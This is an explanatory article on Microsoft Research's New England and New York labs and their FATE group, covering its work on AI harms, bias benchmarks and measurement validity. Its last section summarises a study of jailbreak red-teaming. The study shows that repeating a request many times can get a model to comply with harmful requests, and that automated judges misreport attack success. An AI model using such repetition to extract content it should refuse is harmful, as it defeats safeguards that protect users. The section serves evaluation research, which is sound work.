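# Microsoft Research New England, Microsoft Research New York and the FATE group

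## The two laboratories, their founders and the FATE group

Microsoft Research New England, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Microsoft Research New York City are two laboratories in Microsoft's research division. The first opened in 2008 and the second in 2012, both under the mathematician Jennifer Chayes. Both employ computer scientists alongside economists, sociologists and other social scientists. The New York laboratory has a small group called FATE, which stands for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. FATE's researchers have developed an account of what counts as harm from an AI system. They also argue that testing such a system is a measurement problem, like those social scientists face when they try to quantify concepts such as democracy or intelligence.

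### New England, 2008

Microsoft Research, founded in 1991, lets its scientists choose many of their own problems and publish in the same journals and conferences as university researchers. Most corporate research serves the company's products and stays inside the company. In a job advertisement for the New England laboratory, Microsoft Research offered "an open publications policy" and asked for people who could run an independent research programme. In *Microsoft Research New England's Focus*, an in-house interview from February 2008, Chayes told Knies that the company benefits because visiting academics learn which problems Microsoft cares about, give those problems to their students, and later send the students to Microsoft. She added that much of the company's basic research over the previous fifteen years had ended up in products.

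Before turning to social science, Chayes took a degree in biology, did her graduate work in physics, and taught mathematics at UCLA and the University of Washington. She joined Microsoft in the late 1990s. Christian Borgs, her husband and the new laboratory's deputy director, had been a professor of physics in Germany. The two ran the theory group at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, where Chayes worked on phase transitions in random graphs. In the simplest case, each pair among n people is linked with probability c/n, so each person has about c links. While c is below 1, the network consists of small scattered clusters. Once c passes 1, a giant cluster appears that holds a fixed share of the people, however large n is. Physicists study similar abrupt changes, such as water freezing, and much of their mathematics also applies to random graphs.

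The web and the friendships on a social network are also graphs, so this work led to research on the internet. It was limited there because people do not choose their friends at random. In a September 2008 interview with Xconomy, *"The Best Place in the World" for Interdisciplinary Research*, Chayes said that mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists had done about as much as they could without help. She had just hired danah boyd, an ethnographer who writes the name in lower case and who studied teenagers on MySpace and Facebook. They were already discussing how to change the standard network models to fit boyd's observations, such as that people's circles of online friends tend to shrink with age. Chayes expected more accurate models to give people better recommendations.

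The founders were also open about their commercial motive. Search engines sell advertising space by auction, and whoever writes the auction's rules has to predict how self-interested bidders will respond. This takes economics as much as computer science, and the field is called algorithmic game theory. Borgs told Knies that nobody could really design an online product without thinking about the business strategy, and Chayes spoke of building "the social networks of tomorrow" and finding ways to monetise them. Neither mentioned studying the harm that technology might do in that interview.

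Microsoft (2008) announced the laboratory on 4 February, and the first researchers started work in July. At the official opening, a symposium at MIT on 22 September, Microsoft said the team had 33 people, including interns, postdoctoral researchers and visitors. Chayes wanted this mix and expected that on any given day up to two thirds of the researchers might not be permanent staff. Early projects included the economics of ad auctions and the algorithms that match kidney donors with recipients.

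The social science soon went beyond economics. boyd started full time in January 2009 and anchored the research on social media for three years, as Nancy Baym, a scholar of online communication, wrote in Online Fandom's *Big Announcement*. Baym was about to join the laboratory herself, in 2012, with Kate Crawford and Mary L. Gray. These four were the core of the Social Media Collective, a group of qualitative researchers within the New England laboratory. In *New England Lab Celebrates 5 Years of Interdisciplinary Success*, Knies described their subjects as personal relationships online, the biases in big data, and the way everyday technology shapes people's lives. The work on bias in big data anticipated FATE. Borgs called the hiring "a huge success", given that the laboratory had started from zero in the field.

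### New York, 2012

Microsoft opened the second laboratory, in Manhattan, on 3 May 2012 with 15 founding researchers, and Chayes now ran both laboratories. Low (2012) reported in *Chayes '79 to Serve as Managing Director of New Microsoft Research Lab in NYC* that all 15 came from Yahoo's research arm. Knies wrote this only of the three leaders in Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Research Debuts N.Y.C. Lab*, so "mostly from Yahoo" is the safer description. The leaders were David Pennock, who works between computer science and economics, the sociologist Duncan Watts, and John Langford, a specialist in machine learning.

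New York's social scientists worked differently from the Collective, running experiments online and analysing very large datasets. In a review of the first year, Chayes described how the economist David Rothschild and Microsoft's Xbox team polled players during the 2012 presidential debates and received millions of responses. Rothschild and two colleagues also built an election forecast that was right about every state except Florida. On the Social Media Collective's blog, a member welcomed the newcomers as the data scientists New England had long needed to bridge its disciplines, and was pleased that they all saw the value of working with ethnographers.

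### FATE and its members

Microsoft Research wrote in 2018 that Crawford, Hanna Wallach and Fernando Diaz had founded FATE. Crawford came from the Collective. Diaz was one of the New York laboratory's original 15 members and studied search engines and other systems that determine what information people see.

The three started FATE by March 2017 at the latest, but the exact year is unclear. The group's web page dates from that month, but the group is older. In a curriculum vitae, Diaz lists the founding of FATE among the work done at the New York laboratory between May 2012 and March 2017. Diaz spent the next year at Spotify, then returned to Microsoft in June 2018 to lead a second FATE group in Montreal, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft hires former Spotify researcher to head Montreal AI group* (2018).

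Wallach's career explains the group's later interest in measurement better than any other member's. According to her Microsoft Research biography, she holds a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge and used to work with political scientists and sociologists to build statistical methods for studying organisations through their emails, press releases and meeting transcripts. In 2019 she was general chair of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. She is now a vice president at Microsoft and leads the Sociotechnical Alignment Center (STAC), an applied team that measures the properties of AI systems.

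Crawford's background is in the social and political study of data. The World Economic Forum lists discrimination in machine learning, due process in algorithmic systems and the power dynamics of AI among her subjects. Solon Barocas works on the ethics and policy of automated decisions. He co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, co-founded the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and has held an adjunct post at Cornell University alongside his Microsoft one, according to Data & Society's *Solon Barocas*. Timnit Gebru studied algorithmic bias as a postdoctoral researcher in FATE before joining Google's ethical AI team, according to MITCNC's *Timnit Gebru*.

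boyd seems to have worked alongside FATE and not in it. The group's staff lists from 2025 and 2026 do not include boyd, but that proves little, because by then boyd had announced a move to Cornell. Better evidence comes from how the groups describe themselves. On its own page, Microsoft Research's *FATE*, the group names the Social Media Collective as a separate group with which it works closely, and the Collective was boyd's home. In a post on the social network Bluesky, boyd was sad to be leaving "the sociotechnical team", and was sharing an advertisement for a job in Cambridge with Gray and Tarleton Gillespie, another scholar of social media.

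While at Microsoft, boyd also founded Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, and sat on its board from 2013 to 2023, according to Data & Society's *danah boyd*. In *I'm joining the Cornell faculty!*, boyd (2024) recalled that friends set up a betting pool in 2008 on how long boyd would last at a company. None of them guessed more than seven years, but boyd stayed at Microsoft for almost sixteen. boyd is now a professor of communication at Cornell.

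The founders of the laboratories have left too. Chayes went to the University of California, Berkeley, at the start of 2020, and Borgs also moved there. Susan Dumais, a specialist in information retrieval, was managing director of the New England, New York and Montreal laboratories that year. Lili Cheng, who came from the company's product side, now heads all of Microsoft Research's laboratories in the Americas, according to Microsoft Research's *Lili Cheng*. GeekWire reported that Igor Tsyganskiy replaced Peter Lee as head of Microsoft Research in March 2026 and remained the company's chief information security officer. Lee moved to a new science unit and by the start of October had announced that he was leaving Microsoft, according to Stiffler (2026), in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky to depart*.

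Microsoft Research's *FATE* listed eleven staff members in December 2025 and eight in May 2026, which suggests that the group shrank.

| Staff list | Names |
|---|---|
| On both lists | Agathe Balayn, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Miro Dudík, Darya Moldavskaya, Hanna Wallach, Jenn Wortman Vaughan |
| December 2025 only | Su Lin Blodgett, Alex Chouldechova, Alexandra Olteanu, Matthew Vogel |
| May 2026 only | Wesley Deng |

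Chouldechova's name had gone by 2 February. The other three were still listed on 22 February but were missing from the Microsoft Research list of 6 May. Microsoft gave no reasons on the page, and leaving the list need not mean leaving the company. Olteanu works in Montreal, and the AI institute Mila still placed her at Microsoft in its profile *Alexandra Olteanu* in September 2026, though such profiles can be out of date. Blodgett has also been a researcher in Montreal, so a change in how Microsoft lists its Montreal staff could account for two of the four names, but this is a guess. Even so, the loss is considerable for a group of this size, since three of the four were principal researchers or above.

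### The 2026 reorganisation

In September 2026 Microsoft took AI Frontiers, a unit of about 50 people, out of Microsoft Research. Langford had helped to start the unit, and some of its members were in New York. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) writes that the release of ChatGPT showed that the usual style of Microsoft Research no longer worked, because a lone researcher with a clever idea would arrive late and could not build comparison systems strong enough to convince anyone that the idea mattered. So in 2023 several researchers organised a unit with shared projects and code. Most of the unit worked on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. The New Yorkers were more interested in new basic methods, including a language model design that uses recursion to make models more capable.

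Microsoft moved the unit into Microsoft AI, the much larger division that builds the company's own models and whose leaders came from the start-up Inflection. Langford describes the philosophy there as "scaling, and aggressively not research". He grants that bigger models are better and that the returns to scale are easier to predict, but he objects that the division had given up on research. His objection has some merit. Small models built on the recursive design did as well, or nearly as well, as standard ones trained on about 50% more text, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026). Langford found places for his staff as best he could and left. He writes that every other founding leader of the unit seems to have come to a similar conclusion.

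Microsoft's account is more positive. In an update of 14 September to Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, the unit said it would pursue the "same goal" after the move and called Microsoft AI a natural fit. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Microsoft promised that work on agents and models would continue, and it may well. Langford's objection is about who decides what that work is and whether new methods are considered. He writes as a disappointed party, but he was there for what followed the move, while Microsoft published its statement within days of it.

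There is no sign that FATE was part of the transfer. Neither Langford nor Microsoft mentioned the group when discussing the move, and its subject is far removed from building models. Its page still listed it under the New York laboratory on 2 September, but that was too early to be conclusive.

### Criticism on the company's payroll

FATE's members study the harms of a technology that their employer sells, and their main protection is custom. The custom has held up fairly well. Microsoft has employed Crawford, a critic of the AI industry's power, since 2012, and has made Wallach a vice president. The New England lab was still recruiting for its sociotechnical group, which studies technologies together with the people and institutions around them. Microsoft Research's *Post Doc Researcher* advertisement was for someone who would finish a doctorate by July 2026 in a field such as anthropology,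 history or sociology. Ties to universities help too, because a researcher with a standing outside the company can leave it more easily. Things went badly at Google, where Gebru's time ended in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation.

An open publications policy does not prevent Microsoft from closing, moving or shrinking a team. In March 2023, the company laid off the last members of Ethics and Society, a team that helped product designers apply its AI principles. FATE was a separate group and outlasted it, which may mean that researchers are safer than staff who work on products. Langford's experience counts against that reading. He describes a "basic deal" in Microsoft Research, that good work leads to good things, and fears that it has broken down because his unit did good work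 and was moved without its agreement. He would not be surprised to see this happen again. Tsyganskiy said on taking over that foundational research was essential to Microsoft's success, and that turning it into real-world impact was equally important.

FATE studies harm, so it runs a greater risk of looking dispensable than Langford's AI Frontiers unit, whose work Microsoft wanted, or at least wanted closer to its products. Wallach's applied team gives FATE some protection, because a company that sells AI needs people who can measure what its systems do. This arrangement also gives Microsoft a stake in the results.

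## What the group counts as harm from AI

FATE's account of what counts as harm from AI goes back to *The Problem with Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Barocas, Crawford and Wallach with Aaron Shapiro, a communication scholar. In the paper's terms, an allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a job or a loan, from some people. For example, a bank's software might turn down creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group. A representational harm occurs when a system depicts a group in a way that demeans, stereotypes or erases it, whether or not anyone loses anything as a result. An image search for "nurse" that returns only women does this kind of harm because it repeats a stereotype to everyone who sees the results.

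Statisticians define bias differently, as an estimate's expected value minus the true value, so an estimate is biased if it is too high or too low on average. A kitchen scale that reads ten grams heavy is biased in this sense but harms no social group. A more important case is a model that discriminates without being statistically biased. Suppose a firm has long favoured men, and a model predicts perfectly whom its managers would hire. Its predictions have no statistical error, but they pass the managers' discrimination on to every new applicant. Gizmodo reported that Crawford drew this contrast in a 2017 keynote to machine learning researchers. According to the NeurIPS abstract for *The Trouble with Bias*, part of the trouble is that the definition of bias varies between disciplines.

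### Word embeddings

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or a point in space. Words that occur in similar contexts get nearby points. The directions between points also carry meaning. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so a program can solve analogies by adding and subtracting the numbers. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research New England, tried this on a popular embedding built from Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. One of the answers they got was that man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker.

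To find the stereotypes systematically, they took ten pairs such as she–he and mother–father, subtracted one word's numbers from the other's, and computed the single direction, g, that best accounted for the differences. They measured a word's gender association as the cosine of the angle between the word and g, which is zero for a word that leans neither way. They also had a program generate 150 analogies for she–he and asked ten American crowd workers to judge each one. At least half the workers called 29 of the analogies (19%) stereotyped, including "she" is to "sewing" as "he" is to "carpentry".

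To repair the embedding, the method takes the vector w of each word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and subtracts the part that lies along the same direction g. It rescales the result, w − (w·g)g, to length one. It then places pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" at equal distances from every neutral word. Words that are gendered by definition keep their gender. Afterwards, the workers judged only 6% of the analogies to be stereotyped, and the embedding did about as well as before on standard tests of word similarity.

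Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that the method mostly hid the bias. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards each gender in the original embedding and had an algorithm sort the repaired versions into two clusters, without giving it any gender information. The clusters matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the repair and 50% expected by chance. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Subtracting one direction barely changes most distances between words. Software that screens résumés could therefore still learn to prefer men based on words associated with men.

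The objection is right about the main point, that a low score on g does not make an embedding neutral. But the two teams also disagree about what to remove. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to keep the links among words about football, or among words about fashion. The most male-leaning words in Gonen and Goldberg's test include "training camp" and "teammates", and the female-leaning ones include "sew" and "bra", so some of the clustering must come from topics that the first team meant to preserve. Neither team observed harm to anyone. A stereotyped analogy is at most a representational harm. The allocative harms, a biased résumé screener and a search engine that ranks John's web page above Mary's, were hypothetical.

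### Gender Shades

The evidence is more direct for commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three such products. Existing collections of test photographs were unsuitable for comparing skin types, because light-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. So the researchers gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type using a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. The table gives each product's error rate for each group.

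| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

A buyer told only that Microsoft's classifier was about 94% accurate would not have known that it misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. Poor photographs are unlikely to explain these errors, because the South African portraits were consistent and of good quality, yet every person it misclassified in them was a darker-skinned woman. Skin colour may be only part of the cause, since Buolamwini and Gebru say the training data may also have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting as a woman.

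Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab, and Gebru was in FATE when the paper, an unflattering audit of her employer's product, appeared in February 2018. The tests date from April and May 2017 and may predate her arrival, whose exact date is unclear.

All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. By August 2018 the gap between the best and worst groups had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. The auditors had not shared their set of photographs in the meantime, so the companies are less likely to have simply tuned their software to the test. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, still got 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women wrong. This is decent evidence that naming companies gets them to fix their software, though with only five companies, some could just have been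 better at fixing the problem. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found similar disparities in face recognition, which matches a face to an identity.

Even with equal error rates, the products would still have sorted everyone into male or female by appearance, and Buolamwini and Gebru noted that such labels leave out transgender people. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw its gender classification feature.

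### What "bias" meant in 146 papers

For *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas, Hal Daumé III and Wallach read all 146 papers they could find on bias in language technology. Embeddings were the most common topic, with 54 papers. The four argued that most of the papers never worked out what bias was. Calling a system biased is a moral judgment, so researchers have to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

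They give three findings that researchers had all described as racial bias. In the first, an embedding placed African American names closer to unpleasant words. In the second, software that rates the emotion in a sentence gave different scores when the name in it changed. In the third, a filter for offensive language rated tweets written in African American English as more offensive. The first two concern how people are written about, while the third concerns people's own writing, which a website might hide as a result. Fixing one of these problems would not necessarily help with the others.

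The counts support the complaint. Of the papers, 32% had no apparent moral concern behind them, and many of these treated bias as a problem of accuracy. Thirty papers gave allocative harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Typically, a researcher would measure stereotypes in an embedding and justify the work by what might happen if someone used the embedding to screen job applicants. Blodgett and colleagues quote the 2016 embedding paper as an example. They would rather researchers treated representational harm as serious in its own right, because language is one way some groups keep others in a lower position.

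Their own categories had problems too. They classed differences in a system's accuracy between groups, such as those Gender Shades measured, as representational harm. The fit is awkward, because a face classifier that fails on darker-skinned women serves them badly, whatever it also implies about them. Five years later, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), again including Wallach, listed "quality-of-service harms" separately in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. They also conceded that definitions of representational harm were still too vague, and that researchers used "harm" sometimes for a system's behavior and sometimes for its effects.

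Their remedy comes from the philosophy of language. "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, and the salt's arrival is an effect of that request. Similarly, a chatbot's output can be an act of stereotyping, demeaning or erasure. They define the harm as the act's effect, the further entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. Asserting that gay men are not very masculine is stereotyping because it treats the members of a group as alike and a trait as defining membership. Flattering generalisations can also be stereotypes. Calling bisexual people messed up demeans them, and denying that bisexuality exists erases them.

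These definitions are much more precise than the old ones, but they still don't fully separate act from effect, because Corvi and colleagues hold that entrenchment happens when the system produces the output. On that view, a stereotyping sentence does harm even if nobody reads it. A sceptic who wants evidence that somebody was worse off will have to look to the later effects on people's beliefs and feelings, which Corvi and colleagues also describe.

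### The abstraction traps

The harms described so far come from an AI system's output. Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and three colleagues argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that this focus is too narrow. They took a sociotechnical view, which treats a technology and the people and institutions around it as one system. Computer scientists habitually use abstraction, drawing a boundary around a piece of software, specifying its inputs and outputs, and ignoring the rest. Selbst and his co-authors argue that fairness is a property of the whole sociotechnical system, so drawing the boundary around the software leads to predictable mistakes, which they call traps.

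The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. For example, a hundred men and a hundred women might apply to a company whose engineers have adjusted a scoring tool to recommend 30 of each. Considered alone, the tool is fair by that standard, but recruiters decide whom to interview. If they interview all 30 men and reject ten of the recommended women, the company interviews 30 men and 20 women, and no test of the scores will reveal the disparity. To avoid the trap, the engineers would have to study how recruiters use the scores, and perhaps change what the recruiters see.

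The other traps catch the same tool in different ways:

- **Portability:** the company reuses the tool for another kind of job or in another country, where the old assumptions about qualifications fail.
- **Formalism:** equal recommendation rates leave out parts of fairness that resist a formula, such as whether a rejected applicant gets a reason and a chance to contest it.
- **Ripple effect:** the tool changes the workplace, for instance because managers start to trust the score and stop reading applications.
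- **Solutionism:** the company may have needed no software. If it finds candidates mainly through its employees' friends, better scoring will not reach the people who never hear of the job.

The approach's weakness is that it has no natural stopping point. Engineers can observe the recruiters but seldom control them, let alone the labour market.

Crawford defines harm most broadly. *Atlas of AI* (2021) traces AI back to a lithium mine in Nevada, an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey and the poorly paid workers who label training data, and on to the companies and governments that gain power from it. The book locates much of the harm in how AI is made and who owns it. A hiring tool could treat every applicant fairly and still depend on badly paid labelling and a great deal of electricity. The book shows these connections better than it measures them. Lithium, for example, goes largely into batteries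 for cars and consumer electronics, so AI's share of the damage from mining it is hard to isolate.

### What an engineer can do about it

Some of the group's work gives engineers practical ways to address harm from AI. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru, Wortman Vaughan, Wallach, Crawford and others first circulated in 2018, borrows an idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing their properties and limits. The creator of a dataset answers written questions about why it exists, whom it covers and in what proportions, how the data were collected, whether people consented, and which uses to avoid. Buyers of face-analysis software could have learned from such a sheet how few dark-skinned women were in the test photographs.

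By the time the paper appeared in a journal in 2021, Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun to pilot datasheets in product teams. NeurIPS recommended them, among other formats, to researchers who submitted new datasets. This is good evidence that people adopted the idea. It is harder to tell whether datasheets led them to build less harmful systems, since people can fill in a form carelessly.

Fairlearn, a free software package that Miro Dudík started at Microsoft Research in 2018, breaks a model's results down by group, much as Gender Shades did. It can also retrain the model under a constraint, such as similar approval rates for men and women. Microsoft, which made the tool, reported in 2020 that the accounting firm EY had tried it on a model for deciding loans, using real mortgage data. The gap between men's and women's approval rates fell from 15.3 percentage points to 0.43 in the trial,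 but this gives little information about what happened to any borrower.

These tools resolve the objection for allocative harms and unequal service, where there are decisions or errors to count. They help much less with stereotyping and not at all with the conditions Crawford describes. Fairlearn's developers acknowledge these limits in their user guide, where they explain the abstraction traps.

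### Systems that imitate people

Generative AI has since produced harms that don't fit easily into the original two categories. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines systems meant to imitate people, such as chatbots that play a dead relative and simulated respondents that answer surveys in place of real ones. It sorts the design choices by what the system imitates, what the imitation is for, who controls it, and whom it might hurt. The person imitated and the person talking to the imitation can have quite different interests.

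Better performance does not reliably reduce this harm. A poor imitation of a singer misrepresents the singer, while an excellent one can take away the singer's income. The harm also depends on the system's purpose. Someone may use a system to handle the chore of answering their own email, while their employer may use much the same system to replace them. People may also give up only some control over how they are simulated. An actor, for example, may agree to a simulated scene in a film but object strongly to a simulated political endorsement.

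Some of this fits the 2017 scheme. The lost job is an allocative harm, at least if it is unfair, and a simulated survey respondent that reduces a whole group to one opinion causes a representational harm. Emotional dependence on a chatbot fits neither category well. When the companion app Replika disallowed certain uses, some users were so distressed at losing their AI partners that the company restored some of them. Offering the imitation and withdrawing it could both hurt the same person.

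Olteanu and colleagues decline to offer a how-to guide, and doubt that any general principles would cover so many combinations of choices. They hope developers who see the alternatives laid out will choose more carefully. They acknowledge that they have not shown how particular choices affect people's objections, and propose testing this with experiments that vary one feature at a time.

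## How the group says AI systems should be measured

Measuring how often a chatbot harms people by stereotyping them is harder than counting rejected loan applications, because everyone agrees on what a rejection is but may not agree on what counts as stereotyping. Social scientists have the same difficulty measuring political ideology and social class, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019) proposed in *Measurement and Fairness* that computer scientists borrow their methods.

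### Constructs and validity

A construct is an abstract property, such as socioeconomic status, that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. Socioeconomic status is a person's social and economic position relative to others. A researcher might use income as a stand-in for it, but this assumes that income reflects status, which is wrong for an artist with a low income and a large fortune. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in fairness research come from untested assumptions like this one.

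Their clearest example is software used in American healthcare to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It was meant to find the people who most needed care, but it predicted what each patient's care would cost. Costs depend on access to care as well as on illness, and Black patients had less access. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black, and predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this.

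A measurement should be reliable, meaning that repeating it gives a similar result if nothing has changed. Many American school districts rate teachers by the changes in their pupils' test scores. One such system gave Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A measurement should also be valid, meaning that it captures the concept it is supposed to. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of validity.

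| Kind of validity | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The results look plausible | Measuring status by income puts a chief executive above a barista, as one would expect |
| Content | The measurement covers the whole construct and nothing else | COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending, counts arrests, so it misses crimes that lead to no arrest |
| Convergent | The results agree with other, trusted measurements | A teacher with excellent reviews from her principal and colleagues got a low score |
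| Discriminant | The results don't track some other construct | Healthcare costs partly track race, through access to care |
| Predictive | The results predict related facts that did not go into them | Height should predict weight to some extent |
| Hypothesis | The results support what researchers already know | People with low status should turn out to have worse health |
| Consequential | Using the results has acceptable effects | Schools used the scores in deciding which teachers to keep, which encouraged teaching to the test |

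Validity is a matter of degree, and the checks for it can mislead. For example, COMPAS scores would probably agree with scores from other tools that count arrests, but only because the tools share that flaw.

### From an idea to a number

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, a 2025 position paper by Wallach, Desai and colleagues, extended this approach to generative AI. It adapted a four-level framework that Adcock and Collier published in a political science journal in 2001. A company could use the framework to measure how often its chatbot demeans a social group, which is a representational harm.

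The first level is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by demeaning a group, including conflicting meanings. The second is the systematized concept, the explicit definition the company chooses. The company might pick three groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and list the kinds of statement that count, such as likening a group to animals, objects or a disease. At this point, disabled people could object that the list leaves out calling them "inspirational", without needing to understand any software.

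The third level is the measurement instrument, which could be a set of instructions for human annotators or an AI model that acts as a judge. The fourth level is the measurements it produces. The company also has to decide which replies to sample, because a chatbot will probably behave better in ordinary use than when people are trying to provoke it.

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose 5% of the chatbot's replies are demeaning. The company could report that figure, or it could send each prompt ten times and report the share of prompts that get at least one demeaning reply. If every reply carries the same independent 5% risk, that share is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, for the same chatbot. The gap depends on how the demeaning replies are spread across prompts. If one prompt in twenty always got a demeaning reply and the others never did, both methods would give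 5%.

Now suppose the company uses an automated judge that catches 90% of demeaning replies and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 replies, 500 are demeaning, and the judge catches 450 of them. It also flags 475 of the 9,500 harmless ones. The reported rate is therefore 9.25%, nearly twice the true one, and just over half of the flags are wrong. If engineers then halved the true rate to 2.5%, the reported rate would fall by less than a quarter, to about 7.1%.

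The company can correct for this if it knows how often the judge errs. Let t be the share of demeaning replies that the judge catches, f the share of harmless ones that it flags, and p the true rate. The reported rate r is tp + f(1 − p), which gives p = (r − f)/(t − f). Here p is 0.0425/0.85, or 5%. But to estimate t and f, people have to check a sample of replies by hand, and for that they need a definition of "demeaning".

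Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, leaving annotators to supply their own definitions. For example, crowd workers on two well-known stereotype tests had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. The problem also arises outside social harms. The mathematics benchmark MATH is about problem-solving, while FrontierMath is about what AI might contribute to research, yet people use both to measure "mathematical reasoning". Researchers studying whether models regurgitate their training data have to decide how long a copied passage must be, and a threshold of 30 tokens (words or parts of words) will give a different answer from one of 50. The complaint is a little overstated for mathematics, since Wallach and colleagues concede that most benchmarks there come with at least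 a partial definition.

### An audit of stereotype tests

The best evidence for the complaint is *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021), which audits four benchmarks made of paired sentences. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure whether a language model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence or to its alternative. WinoBias and Winogender test whether software correctly identifies whom "he" or "she" refers to when the person's job is unusual for their gender.

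The title comes from a StereoSet test that begins with someone liking Norwegian salmon ("Norwegian" is misspelt). The model then chooses between an exchange student who stars in art shows and plays and one who stars in the football team. The dataset labels this a test for racial stereotypes. A CrowS-Pairs test compares a Scottish racehorse with an American one.

Four of the researchers drew up a list of faults and checked a random sample of 100 tests from each dataset, or all 120 for Winogender. The table shows the share of tests with no faults, and the share with either no faults or only basic ones such as typos and mismatched grammar.

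| Benchmark | No faults (%) | No faults or only basic ones (%) |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 6 | 10 |
| StereoSet, between sentences | 0 | 9 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3 | 7 |
| WinoBias, grammar is enough | 38 | 48 |
| WinoBias, needs world knowledge | 22 | 28 |
| Winogender | 58 | 59 |

Proofreading would therefore have fixed few of the tests. The more serious faults included sentence pairs that contained no stereotype, compared a nationality with a race, or had one sentence that made no sense, such as one about a rich man with very little money.

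One fault was enough to fail a test, and the people who wrote the list of faults also applied it. A flawed test can still detect some bias, so the 97% of CrowS-Pairs that failed is not necessarily worthless, but the failures make the overall scores very hard to interpret. Both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs treat a model as ideal if it prefers the stereotype half the time, and they give the test about racehorses as much weight as a slur against a persecuted minority.

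### Red-teaming scores and automated judges

In red teaming, testers try to make a system misbehave, often with a jailbreak, a trick that gets it to comply with a request it should refuse. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the trick worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that many comparisons of these rates are unsound.

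In one published comparison on Meta's Llama 2 model, a new jailbreak had a success rate of 89% and an older one had 31%. The testers generated one reply per request with the older method, but with the new one they generated 392 and used a second model to pick the most promising. Even if each reply had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time, so the extra tries could account for much of the new method's lead.

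To check, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on 100 harmful requests, with 49 replies at each of 49 settings. The success rate for single replies stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the rate for at least one success in 49 rose with randomness. The more random settings gave more of the requests a small chance of success, and repetition turned those small chances into successes. In another test, they repeated each request 50 times without a jailbreak and succeeded on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a sophisticated jailbreak should beat simple repetition by more than five percentage points.

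Some of the "harmful" requests were not harmful either. One set included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. It also had ten political requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two plainly did not.

A comparison can be unfair even when the same judge scores every system, because the judge may make different errors on each. In an example the researchers constructed, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, it catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, so the reported success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. A buyer would wrongly conclude that the first system was safer. Real judges also vary in this way. Another team had noticed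 that its judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, and that this was rare with other models.

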